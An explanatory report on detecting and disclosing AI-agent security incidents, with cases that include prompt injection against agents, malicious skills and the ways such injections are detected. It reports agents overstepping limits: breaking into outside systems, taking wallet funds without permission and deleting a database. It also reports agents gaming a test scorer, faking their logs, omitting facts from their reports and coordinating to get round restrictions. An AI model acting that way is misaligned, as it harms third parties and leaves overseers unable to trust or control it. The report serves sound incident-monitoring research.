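# Security incident reporting for AI agents: who detects incidents, what outsiders can see, and why realised losses go unmeasured

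## What is a security incident involving an AI agent, and who sees which part of it?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, accounts or money. An agent that manages a calendar, for example, will read the inbox, write to the people concerned, move meetings and check for replies, mostly without asking anyone. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts to work out how to report attacks on such systems. It starts from the point that, because an agent works towards a goal, its failures unfold across a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and memory accesses, whereas a chatbot's failure may lie in a single question and answer.

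A security incident involving an AI agent is, roughly, an event in which someone attacks the agent. Besides the attacker, three parties matter. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent, whose funds, data and credentials the agent can reach. The developer builds the model or the agent software. The platform is the shared service where agents post, trade or fetch add-ons, such as Moltbook, a forum where agents write and humans observe, or ClawHub, a marketplace for users of the agent software OpenClaw. One company can fill two of these roles, as when a laboratory tests its own agent. Each party keeps different records, which is much of the reason it is hard to learn what was lost in an attack.

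### How an attack reaches an agent

Prompt injection is text placed where an agent will read it and written so that the agent treats it as an instruction. It works because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the web page it has just opened as one run of text, and cannot reliably distinguish which part has authority. One example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers demonstrated in June 2025. The attacker sends an email containing hidden instructions. When the user later asks Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot retrieves the email along with other material, follows the instructions and sends private data to the attacker. The user never has to click on anything in the email. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*).

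How much an attacker gains depends on what the operator has connected to the agent. Tran (2026), in *Lessons from Moltbook*, points out that the attacker may inherit every permission the agent already had, such as access to the inbox, calendar, files and connected services. Tran also notes that some injections are stored in an agent's memory and take effect later, which makes it hard to trace a harmful act back to the text that caused it.

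A skill is an add-on, made of instructions and often code, that an agent installs to gain an ability. *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenSourceMalware found 14 malicious skills on the ClawHub marketplace, uploaded within days, that posed as cryptocurrency trading tools and infected the computers of people who installed them. One reached the marketplace's front page and tricked users, rather than their agents, into pasting a command that downloaded scripts for stealing data or emptying wallets.

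### From exposure to loss amount

Five stages lie between a weakness and a known sum of money.

| Stage | Meaning | Record it leaves | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | A weakness or leaked credential that someone could use, whether or not anyone has | Open databases, published code, marketplace files | The platform or developer; often anyone who looks |
| Attempt | An attack that someone launched, whether or not any agent acted on it | Posts, comments and malicious skills; emails and private messages | Everyone, for public posts and skills; sender, recipient and service provider for the rest |
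| Agent action | The step at which the agent did the harmful thing, such as signing a transfer or sending a file | The agent's activity log: what it read, its reasoning, its tool calls | The operator, the developer or the company hosting the agent |
| Realised loss | Money, data or access that a real party lost, as distinct from what it could have lost | Bank and wallet records, access records, the operator's own knowledge | The operator and its bank or exchange; a public ledger for many cryptocurrency transfers |
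| Loss amount | The size of that loss, after any recovery | Account statements, repair bills, insurance claims | The operator and whomever it chooses to tell |

Suppose someone uses a dozen accounts to post a message 400 times on a public forum for agents. The message tells every agent to send 0.05 ether, a cryptocurrency, to a certain address or lose its account. The exposure is that agents on the forum hold wallets and read whatever appears there. The attempt is the 400 posts, which anyone with a browser can count. *When Agents Talk* (2026) classed over 3,000 of 228,684 posts on Moltbook, a real platform, as malicious, including scams, phishing and prompt injections.

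Three agents load the page. The first only summarises the thread for its operator. The second prepares the payment, but its operator has set the wallet to require approval and refuses the payment. The third pays 0.05 ether. None of them writes a reply, so the three look the same from the forum. The forum's servers may record which accounts fetched the page, but not what the agents then did with their wallets. The operators and the companies that supply the models have the agents' logs, which would show this. Even the owner of the third agent's wallet may not notice the loss if the agent makes dozens of small payments a day.

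The demand names an address, so an outsider can look it up on the public ledger and see any payments it receives. The ledger doesn't record why a payment was made. It could come from the third agent, from a gullible human, or from the attacker moving his own funds. Timing can rule out some links between posts and payments. *Form Without Function* (2026) took a preliminary sample of transactions that appeared in Moltbook posts and found that several had happened well before the posts. It leaves open how far the platform's agents influence real transactions.

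The number of posts also doesn't set a minimum or maximum for the loss, since four hundred posts may lead to no payments and a single post that ten thousand agents read may lead to thousands.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose definitions several databases and proposals have adopted, uses "AI incident" only for events that lead to harm, though in everyday speech this whole story is an incident. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI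 hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Financial harm counts as harm to property, so the third agent's payment makes the invented case an incident. If nobody had paid, the 400 posts would have been a hazard.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, like the payment that the second operator refused. The OECD classifies near misses as hazards. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, counts any "alleged harm or near harm event" as an incident, so it could include the refused payment. This choice substantially affects the totals. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, so more than a third of its entries concern harm that might have happened. Treating all 14,530 entries as harmful events would overstate the number of such events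 by more than half.

How to count incidents is also unsettled. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) ask whether a failure that recurs, or a harm spread over many people, is one incident or many. If the forum post emptied fifty wallets, one catalogue might list one incident and another might list fifty, even though the total loss was the same.

Near misses are useful because they reveal a weakness before it causes harm, and older high-risk fields routinely collect them. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted equivalent for AI. The operator who refused the payment now knows that her agent follows strangers' instructions. She has little reason to tell anyone, so the people running the forum, the developer and the other operators learn nothing from the near miss.

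*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events, counts harm as realised only if an actual person or organisation bore the consequences. Showing that an attack works on a product already in use is not enough by itself. The registry defines consequences broadly, so realised harm does not necessarily mean stolen money. One research project qualified because 11,908 leaked credentials turned out to work and the affected vendors had to revoke or replace keys.

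Unlike stolen money, a copied file doesn't disappear from where it was kept, so its owner sees nothing wrong. But confidentiality is already lost once a stranger has the copy, even if they never use it.

### Attacked agents and agents that overstep

Some harmful events involving an agent have no attacker. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish between security, which protects the AI system from malicious outsiders, and safety, which protects outsiders from the AI system. In a security incident, someone exploits the agent, normally harming its operator. In a safety or control incident, the agent goes beyond what its operator or someone else allowed, and the harm may fall on the operator or a third party.

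Two cases in Kumar and colleagues' catalogue show that this distinction is a poor guide to loss. EchoLeak was designed as an attack and was serious, but the catalogue records it as demonstrated rather than realised because nobody documented harm to a customer. In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a software-building service, reportedly deleted a production database during a change freeze, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. The data loss was real even though there was no attacker.

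A control incident can also involve unauthorised spending. On 26 June 2026, an internal OpenAI research model was updating a cryptocurrency trading app and needed tokens to pay fees on Sepolia, a test network for the Ethereum blockchain. According to *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026), it paid them from a wallet it had no permission to use. *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*, from Tom's Guide, reports that the model had failed to get free test tokens, so it wrote a script that derived accounts from publicly known recovery phrases, the strings of words that generate a wallet's keys. The script found 362 addresses, one of which held enough tokens. Before spending them, the model wrote in its reasoning about whether doing so was ethical and concluded that the tokens were effectively abandoned and worthless.

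On the five-stage chain, this case has a clear agent action and, strictly speaking, a realised loss, since tokens left an account without the holder's permission, though the amount was close to nothing. OpenAI discovered the event on 25 September, three months after it happened, and the model's final report on its task had omitted the source of the funds. An operator who relies on an agent's own summary may therefore miss the step that matters most, and needs the full log.

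Some events belong to both kinds. Pustozerova and colleagues mention recent cases at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents exceeded their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Such a case is a failure of control for the developer and a break-in for the company whose system the agent entered. In either kind of incident, somebody has to establish who lost what, and how much. This may be harder for a control incident, because a harmed outsider has no access to the agent's log and may have no reason to suspect that an agent was involved.

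### Where the public record stops

The central problem in reporting agent incidents is that the early stages of the chain are largely public and the last two are mostly private. Outsiders can see posts, skills and open databases. Losses and their amounts appear in the accounts of operators, who seldom have to publish them. Agent actions are partly visible. Outsiders can see a reply or an upvote on a forum, but usually not a transfer of files from the operator's own machine. Sidhu and colleagues observe that no single actor can see every indicator of harm, because the indicators are scattered among developers, cloud providers, partner companies and application makers.

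Outsiders can see the early stages of an attack only if it uses a public place. EchoLeak worked through an inbox, and nobody outside the organisation concerned could have counted such emails. A tally of malicious posts and skills therefore leaves out an unknown share of attempts.

Logs could in principle connect an attempt to a loss. Ezell and colleagues say a complete log would contain the prompts, the outside text the agent read, its reasoning, and every action it took through a tool. In practice, different parties hold different parts of this information. The developer may have the reasoning, while the user knows which accounts and permissions the agent had. When Ezell and colleagues wrote their paper, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, kept them longer where it had detected a breach of its usage policies, and kept nothing under its agreements with some approved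 customers. An operator who finds money missing after six weeks may therefore have no log to consult. Pustozerova and colleagues add that the manipulated text may exist only while the agent runs, and that a compromised agent may alter its own logs.

Ezell and colleagues note that public databases rely on news articles and voluntary submissions, and lack the logs that would show why an agent complied. The reporting duty in the EU's AI Act depends on harm rather than on the compromise of an agent, so someone must find the harm before the duty applies. Kumar and colleagues included a field for the size of financial losses in their registry, but left it out of their analysis because too few of their sources gave enough information to fill it.

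## Who notices agent incidents first, and how long until the public hears?

The company that runs an agent usually has the fullest record of what the agent did, but someone else noticed first in several of the best-known cases of 2026. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, reviews what OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. The four companies gave roughly 30 accounts of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or evaluation, and about half of those incidents reached an outside party. The true number of incidents is probably over 80, by the co-founder's tally.

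Five of the cases appear below. In each, a laboratory was still training or testing the agent, so the laboratory was both developer and operator. The agent harmed outsiders who had never chosen to use it.

| Case | Status of the agent | Date of event (2026) | First known to notice | Disclosure | Loss stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Under evaluation | 9–13 July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July | Access to some internal datasets and service credentials |
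| Australian Medicare portal | In training or under evaluation | 18 June | OpenAI, in August | OpenAI told the government on 10 September | Unauthorised access |
| Three break-ins by Claude models | Under evaluation | From April | Anthropic, in late July | Anthropic, 30 July | Credentials; several hundred database rows; malicious code run on 15 systems |
| Breach by Google's Gemini | In training or under evaluation | May | The press | Google confirmed it about four months later | Unauthorised access |
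| DseWiki, a German website | In internal experiments | 11 May–22 June | The site's administrator, who took it for spam | Outside researchers, 4 September | Overwritten pages and the administrator's time |

The entries in the last column describe what the agents reached or took, but none gives the amount of money lost.

### The companies that hold the logs

An operator's monitoring is more useful if it covers the systems the agent acts on as well as the agent itself. The TechRadar article points out that even when an outside vendor hosts the agent, the customer has the logs of its own cloud services, code and data. The agent doesn't write those logs, so the customer can use them to check the agent's report of what it did. They show which account opened a file or signed a transfer, but not why. An agent that has obeyed a hidden instruction still uses its valid credentials, so the log entries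 for its actions may look like ordinary work.

The developer can look for the reason in the agent's transcript, provided someone reads it. Mondaq's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds For Organizations Deploying AI Agents* reports that Anthropic found its Claude models had broken into the live systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. After OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Six had led to real break-ins. The models' instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the machines to the internet. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which provided the test environment, had known about the connection.

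Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a reviewer who read a random one per cent of the transcripts would have had roughly a 6 per cent chance of finding any of the six. The earliest incident dated from April, but Anthropic started its review and published the results within nine days, so most of the delay came before anyone started looking. In one incident the model identified its target as real and stopped, but this does not seem to have alerted anybody at the time. Anthropic says that the tests lacked the monitoring it uses on its public models, and that those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. This may well be true, but it is the company's own judgement of what would have happened.

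One of Anthropic's models sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and the tip went undetected for 72 days, according to TechRadar. OpenAI took about as long, three months, to notice the spent test tokens.

The Medicare case involved two delays. An OpenAI agent accessed the portal on 18 June, OpenAI learned of it in August, and the Australian government heard on 10 September, 84 days after the event. OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to find out, depending on the day in August, and the remaining 10 to 40 days to tell the government. Better monitoring would shorten only the first delay, because the second depends on the company's decision to disclose and on whether the event met a legal threshold for reporting.

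### The party harmed

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, was much quicker. It noticed an intrusion into its own systems and published an account within days. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The company was still working out whether the intruder had reached partner or customer data.

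Hugging Face could also tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack from end to end, but it took longer to establish whose agents they were. The public still didn't know when Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) covered the story on 20 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents that day and disclosed this on 21 July.

In a later technical timeline, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the attacker's actions between 9 and 13 July. It used the agent's logs on an outside service that runs code, and few victims could expect to obtain such logs. A victim's own system records can show which files an intruder opened, but seldom who sent the intruder or what it was trying to do.

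A harmed party may also notice the harm and mistake its cause. DseWiki, a site for German programmers, is about 25 years old and had received around ten edits in the previous 20 years. Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* reports that automated accounts began writing on it on 11 May. At the peak they created roughly 400 pages a day, while the administrator, who thought the pages were spam, deleted about 100. The agents replaced the front page with their own links nine times, and the administrator restored it each time. About half the accounts had names that seemed to refer to OpenAI, which was a clue to their origin, but anyone can choose such a name, and a person clearing spam has little reason to investigate it.

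### Researchers, journalists and government evaluators

Four independent researchers found the wiki in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agent activity. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, reports more than 15,000 edits. The agents had used the site as a message board, exchanging answers to test questions and advice on getting round restrictions.

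The researchers linked the accounts to OpenAI through their names, server records that pointed to Microsoft's Azure cloud, and later visits to the site by OpenAI employees. Each clue is circumstantial, since many companies rent Azure servers and OpenAI's staff might visit any site that mentioned the company. The link was settled only when OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used the wiki (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*).

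The researchers could not tell from the wiki whether anyone at OpenAI had already known about the activity. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* relays a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had learnt of it weeks before it became public. OpenAI denied a claim that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. According to NDTV's *Thousands Of AI Agents. One Wiki*, the company afterwards described the episode as misalignment, meaning that its agents had pursued aims it had not intended, and not as a security breach that called for urgent disclosure. This classification seems to have affected how quickly OpenAI went public. It disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack a day after tracing it, but acknowledged the wiki activity only after outsiders had published.

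Reporters depend on insiders who are willing to talk and on events that make a good story, and they rarely see the logs. Google's confirmation came after a press report, so it is unclear when Google found out and whether it would otherwise have told anyone.

Government evaluators are unusual in that they run agents themselves and keep the full transcripts but have no product to protect. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, discusses an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported alongside those at Hugging Face and Anthropic. It concludes that in all of them a model acted against real systems without specific authorisation. So an evaluator may detect an incident that its own test has caused. But it learns little about agents that ordinary people have connected to their email and bank accounts, because it watches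 only its own tests.

### What OpenAI's records added in the Hugging Face case

OpenAI let three outsiders examine its records of the Hugging Face attack. Two came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for the analysis. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another.

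These records contained information that Hugging Face's lacked. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 per cent were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

The records also changed the account of why the agents broke in. In July The Decoder had written, based on OpenAI's own report, that they did it to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test. METR found that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and were looking for a way to make the scorer pass them anyway.

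METR could estimate how much it was missing, which outsiders working from public traces can rarely do. The investigators took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages, and the transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of those agents' activity on the board. OpenAI had first supplied only about 285 transcripts, which it picked by searching for signs of intrusion. After METR raised questions about that dataset, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the board.

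Even with access, the investigators had incomplete evidence. In over 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent had somewhere faked the record of its own actions. The cases METR found were all small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The investigators also left most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and nobody noticed for some time. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Somewhat reassuringly, none involved an agent effectively disabling its monitors or erasing evidence from its logs.

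OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, and it limited direct quotation of the agents' reasoning to 30 passages. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR also admits that some of its drafting decisions were affected by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

The largest gap is in what outsiders know about the losses. The investigators had the best access of any outsiders, but by agreement they did not examine the extent of the security compromise, so the public still depends on Hugging Face to say what the agents took. The investigators confirmed from the transcripts that the agents lost access to Hugging Face's systems on 13 July, as Hugging Face had reported. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers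 investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings.

### Searching public traces for agents out of control

Open-source intelligence is the collection and analysis of information that anyone can obtain, so it needs no permission from the company concerned. The discovery of the wiki is an example. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) asked whether the same approach could detect loss of control, meaning AI systems operating outside human control. They drew up a list of 12 observable traces from the literature and 14 interviews with practitioners, and rated each for how feasible it is to monitor and how much it would reveal.

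Transcripts that users publish of an AI system defying or manipulating them rated high for both value and feasibility. Network traffic to the companies that run the largest models rated medium for feasibility but high for value, because an agent that relies on such a model has to contact it at every step of its reasoning. Signs that a system was copying itself to other machines would also be very revealing, but outsiders could seldom see them without access from a regulator. Round-the-clock activity at an inhuman pace rated low for value because it is easy to imitate.

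The paper is dated 23 June, the day after the edits to DseWiki stopped. Bollinger and colleagues wrote that they could not test their framework on real incidents because nobody had confirmed any. A plausible test case of more than 15,000 edits was on a public website at the time, but nobody was looking there. The clues that later identified the agents resemble one of the traces they listed, the typical names and cloud providers that agents use. They had rated that trace medium on both counts.

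The paper is somewhat too optimistic. It presents its three favoured methods as independent of the AI laboratories, but one depends largely on traffic records held by cloud companies, which the paper concedes are not the ones watching for such risks. Its more cautious finding, that open sources cannot by themselves detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence, is easier to accept. Open sources are weakest when an agent runs entirely on its owner's machine.

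The most developed example of the transcript method is the Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs. It searches the social network X for posts in which users show an AI system misbehaving. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, explain how it works. They were looking for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the user or developer does not share, and for related behaviour such as ignoring a direct instruction. (Shaffer Shane also advised Bollinger's team, so their high rating of the method is not an independent endorsement.)

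Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, the team collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, used words for scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. A stronger model then scored each of these from 0 to 9, and 895 reached the threshold of 5. The team merged reports of the same event, which left 698 incidents.

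Most of the 698 are weak evidence individually, since 516 scored exactly 5, a level that allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about credibility. None scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that case, an agent offered code to a widely used software library and, when a volunteer maintainer rejected it, published a blog post shaming him. The maintainer had already written about it himself, so the Observatory was picking up a report from the person harmed.

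To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts and the team compared their ratings with the models'. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the chosen model's ratings agreed with the experts' consensus at 0.77, while the two experts' ratings agreed with each other at 0.70. The result is good, but it can't show what share of the 698 incidents is false, because the team chose the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour and used the same posts to pick the best of nine models. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that some screenshots may be fake and some users' accounts exaggerated, and suggest contacting the posters where more certainty is needed.

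The monthly count rose 4.9-fold over the period, from 65 to 319, while posts expressing a negative reaction to AI rose only 1.3-fold. The rise therefore probably doesn't just reflect more complaining. It could still reflect more people using agents, which the comparison doesn't correct for. *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents* gives a later figure of 306 incidents for July 2026, nearly double June's, and AInauten's *Sharp rise in incidents of AI escaping users' control, research finds* calls this a new high. But that is about ten a day, the same rate as in the month to 12 March, so either the count had fallen in between or the method had changed.

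Unlike the laboratory cases, the Observatory's data mostly concern agents that people were using, and those users detect the incidents. Users can't post about deceptions they never notice, so the method mainly finds deceptions that failed. A company that has lost customer data or money through its agent is also unlikely to post a screenshot on X.

### Seventy days, for the incidents that came out

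Manifold Security, which sells security products for AI agents, keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which an agent took harmful actions that its operator did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes the ledger as of 30 October, when it covered 59 incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from the agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Companies fully disclosed the root cause in 24 per cent of the incidents (about 14) and gave the exact model and version in 12 per cent (about seven).

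The 70-day figure probably understates the usual delay. It leaves out incidents that companies have never disclosed, including any from 2025 that have already stayed secret for a year. It also includes recent incidents only if they were disclosed quickly. For example, an incident that began in September 2026 could be in the ledger on 30 October only if it was disclosed in less than 60 days. However, a single review of old logs, like Anthropic's, can raise the figure by adding several long delays at once.

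The figures on root cause depend more on Manifold's judgement. IT Brew does not give the criteria for "fully" disclosing a cause, and a company may not have disclosed one because it hasn't found it yet. Manifold also has a commercial interest in showing that disclosure is poor. But it built the ledger from public reports, so others can check the dates and look for the missing details.

The five cases in the table are consistent with the ledger, but some are probably also in it, so those aren't independent confirmation. Hugging Face published its disclosure seven days after the first action it later recovered. Anthropic disclosed its incidents three to four months after the earliest one, and Google's confirmation came after about four months. The researchers' report on the wiki came 116 days after the first edits.

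Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity-verification company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days was a long delay, but accepted that a company may need time to fix the weakness first. Jack Nelson, head of security at the software company Ivanti, told IT Brew that it may be right to warn the software's users before telling the public. Manifold measured only public disclosure, so its median doesn't show how often companies warn users first.

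## What can outsiders learn from a platform where agents post in public?

Anyone could read attacks on Moltbook, a site resembling Reddit, within minutes of their appearing, while a company's disclosure can take months. Researchers have since collected millions of Moltbook posts, so the site is a good test of how much public text alone can reveal about attacks on agents. Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026. Accounts post and comment in topic forums called submolts and vote on one another's contributions. Its founder said he had left all the coding to AI. Meta bought the site in March 2026.

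### How agents read the site

Moltbook was designed for agents that run on OpenClaw, which keeps an agent working continuously on its owner's computer. The owner connects the agent by installing a skill with instructions to add Moltbook to the agent's regular tasks. According to *Form Without Function*, the agent then downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server at fixed intervals and works through it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. The interval was a few hours until Moltbook shortened it to 30 minutes on 5 February. So an agent regularly reads text by strangers when its owner may not be watching.

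The schedule also affects how many agents see a post. *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, a report by the security research group Zenity Labs, found that when spam was heavy, an ordinary post in the main forum stayed among the 15 newest for less than a minute. Elsewhere the report gives a post's visible time as five to ten minutes. If every agent looked at the newest posts once every 30 minutes, at a random moment, a post visible for one minute would reach about one agent in 30, and one visible for ten minutes would reach one in three. Some posts also stayed in the "Hot" list for more than 17 days, where agents fetched them repeatedly. Two posts with the same text could therefore have had very different numbers of readers.

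### The open database

On 31 January, researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change Moltbook's production database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the site's pages contained a key to Supabase, the service that hosted the database. Publishing such a key is normally safe, because rules in the database control which rows a visitor may see or change. Moltbook had not set up those rules.

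With the key, Wiz could read about 1.5 million authentication tokens, each of which works like a password for one agent's account. It could also read 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained keys to OpenAI accounts.

Wiz contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC, and by 01:00, after several rounds of fixes, Moltbook had closed the last gap that Wiz knew of. The first round stopped outsiders from reading the most sensitive tables, but Wiz could still edit posts, which it confirmed by replacing the text of a live post with a test message.

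The exposure is well established, since Wiz both read the data and made a change. Another researcher, Jamieson O'Reilly, found the open database independently, according to The Decoder's *OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot) and Moltbook let attackers walk through the front door*. If two parties found it within four days of the launch, a third may well have done so without telling anyone.

Nobody has shown that anyone misused the database, however. The only change Wiz describes is one it made itself, and it leaves open whether others changed posts, votes or karma, the site's reputation score. The security company Tenable writes in *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook* that the entire database "was compromised", which readers could easily take to mean that someone stole it, but Wiz's evidence shows only that someone could have. The database's access records might settle the matter, but if anyone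 kept them, Moltbook or its hosting company would have them, and presumably now Meta.

Even a confirmed theft of tokens would not be a theft of money, because a token lets its holder post as an agent but doesn't open the owner's computer or wallet. To reach those, an attacker would have to post a prompt injection that other agents read and followed. The OpenAI keys could cause losses more directly, because anyone with a working key can run up charges on its owner's account. Those charges would appear on the owner's bill, which outsiders can't see.

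The figure of 1.5 million tokens overstates the number of possible victims, because the same database listed about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Nothing stopped a person from registering thousands of agents.

### Collecting the posts

Most research on Moltbook has relied on the site's public content. In passive collection, a program repeatedly saves a platform's newest content without posting or voting. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) describes one such program, which requests the 50 newest posts every two minutes and refreshes the agents' profiles every 15. The release it documents runs from 27 January to 14 April and contains 2,615,098 posts and 1,213,007 comments.

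The program can collect at most 50 posts every two minutes, or 36,000 a day. The median day in March and April had 20,421 posts, so Gautam and colleagues consider their coverage of posts in those months nearly complete. But on 9 February, accounts published 371,085 posts, and the program collected fewer than a tenth of them.

A daily total below the limit doesn't guarantee good coverage either, because posts arrive in bursts. *When Agents Talk* identified two coordinated spam campaigns that produced thousands of posts, with a peak of about 5,000 in one minute. That minute accounts for roughly 2 per cent of all posts in the paper's 17-day sample. A program that fetches 50 posts at a time would miss nearly all of such a burst, at least on its first pass.

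The Archive's coverage of comments is much worse. Among posts that Moltbook lists as having comments, only 23.8 per cent have any in the Archive. *Form Without Function* separately collected 6.7 million comments in 40 days, more than five times as many as the Archive holds for 78 days. Attackers use comments too. When Tenable's researcher, posing as an agent, posted in the main forum, the first three replies were all spam, including one request that the agent run an installation command and another that it share its cryptocurrency wallet.

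Some attacks may leave no trace in the Archive. It contains no private messages, and when the program collects a post more than once, the published data include only the latest version. If an attacker replaces a malicious post with harmless text after agents have read it, the Archive may therefore contain only the harmless text.

### When a post counts as an attack

Gautam and colleagues flagged 9,247 of the 2,615,098 posts, or 0.35 per cent, as prompt injection. They flagged 50,926, or 1.95 per cent, as showing signs of a pump-and-dump, a scheme in which promoters talk up a token to sell their own holdings at a higher price. Both counts come from a program that searches each post for fixed text patterns. The 11 patterns for prompt injection include hidden tags, commands that send a request to a web service, and phrases that tell an agent to ignore its earlier instructions.

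Pattern matching takes little compute, and anyone with the same posts and patterns will get the same count. But a pattern cannot distinguish an attack from a discussion of one, so a post that quotes a malicious post to warn others will match. A post explaining how to use Moltbook may also match, because agents use the site through the kind of web commands the patterns look for. The patterns also miss attackers who avoid the usual phrases. Gautam and colleagues call the labels approximate. The pump-and-dump label is particularly weak evidence of harm, since a promise that a token is going "to the moon" alone triggers it, whether or not anyone bought the token.

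Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, studied the first nine days of the same Archive, so their results are not an independent check on its coverage. Those nine days included 27,269 agents, 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments. Using their own patterns, they found 15,915 attacks of seven types. They put this at about 4 per cent of all content, although their figures give 3.3 per cent. Injected web commands made up 61.5 per cent of the attacks, and what they call prompt injection only 3.7 per cent.

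Gautam and colleagues count both of these as prompt injection. Zhang and colleagues' counts for the two add up to about 10,400 over nine days, more than Gautam and colleagues found in 78 days. Most of the difference is probably because Zhang and colleagues included comments, but the two teams may also have used different patterns. A news story could report either figure as the number of prompt injections on Moltbook.

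One of Zhang and colleagues' examples of prompt injection is a post that describes a flaw in Moltbook's voting system and includes working code to exploit it. They call it both a bug report and an attack tutorial. The post may well have been harmful, but it is not a prompt injection in the usual sense, because it describes the flaw openly and does not present an instruction as if it came from the reader's operator.

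Zhang and colleagues also report that attack posts had a mean score of 309, against 51 for other posts, and conclude that the platform amplifies attacks. This conclusion depends heavily on four posts with between 586,000 and 731,000 votes each. Even if all 15,915 flagged items were posts, those four would supply 56 per cent of their combined score. Their vote totals are also doubtful, because no more than 10,037 agents were active in any 24 hours and the voting system had a known flaw. The scores are therefore little evidence of how many agents read the attacks.

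A language model can classify posts better than fixed patterns can because it can use context. In *When Agents Talk*, a model first separated benign posts from the rest, then sorted the rest into toxic, manipulative and malicious. Specialists reviewed about 400 posts from all categories and adjusted the model's instructions. They disagreed with its labels most often over manipulation. A cybersecurity expert then reviewed the posts the model had flagged as malicious.

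The study's classifier labelled 18.28 per cent of posts harmful, but about 70 per cent of those were in the manipulative category, where it was least reliable. The malicious category, with 3,378 posts, is better evidence of attempted attacks. These figures need careful reading because the third-largest topic in the study's list of popular topics covers security incidents, malicious skills and whether agents should trust other people's code, and many of those posts presumably discuss attacks without making any.

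*Form Without Function* used a third method. It started with 44,376 posts labelled by human experts, then gave every other post or comment the label of the group it most resembled. This classed 7.2 per cent as malicious. But a warning about a scam uses much the same words as the scam, so this method may confuse the two.

| Study | Material | Method | Flagged as attacks or malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
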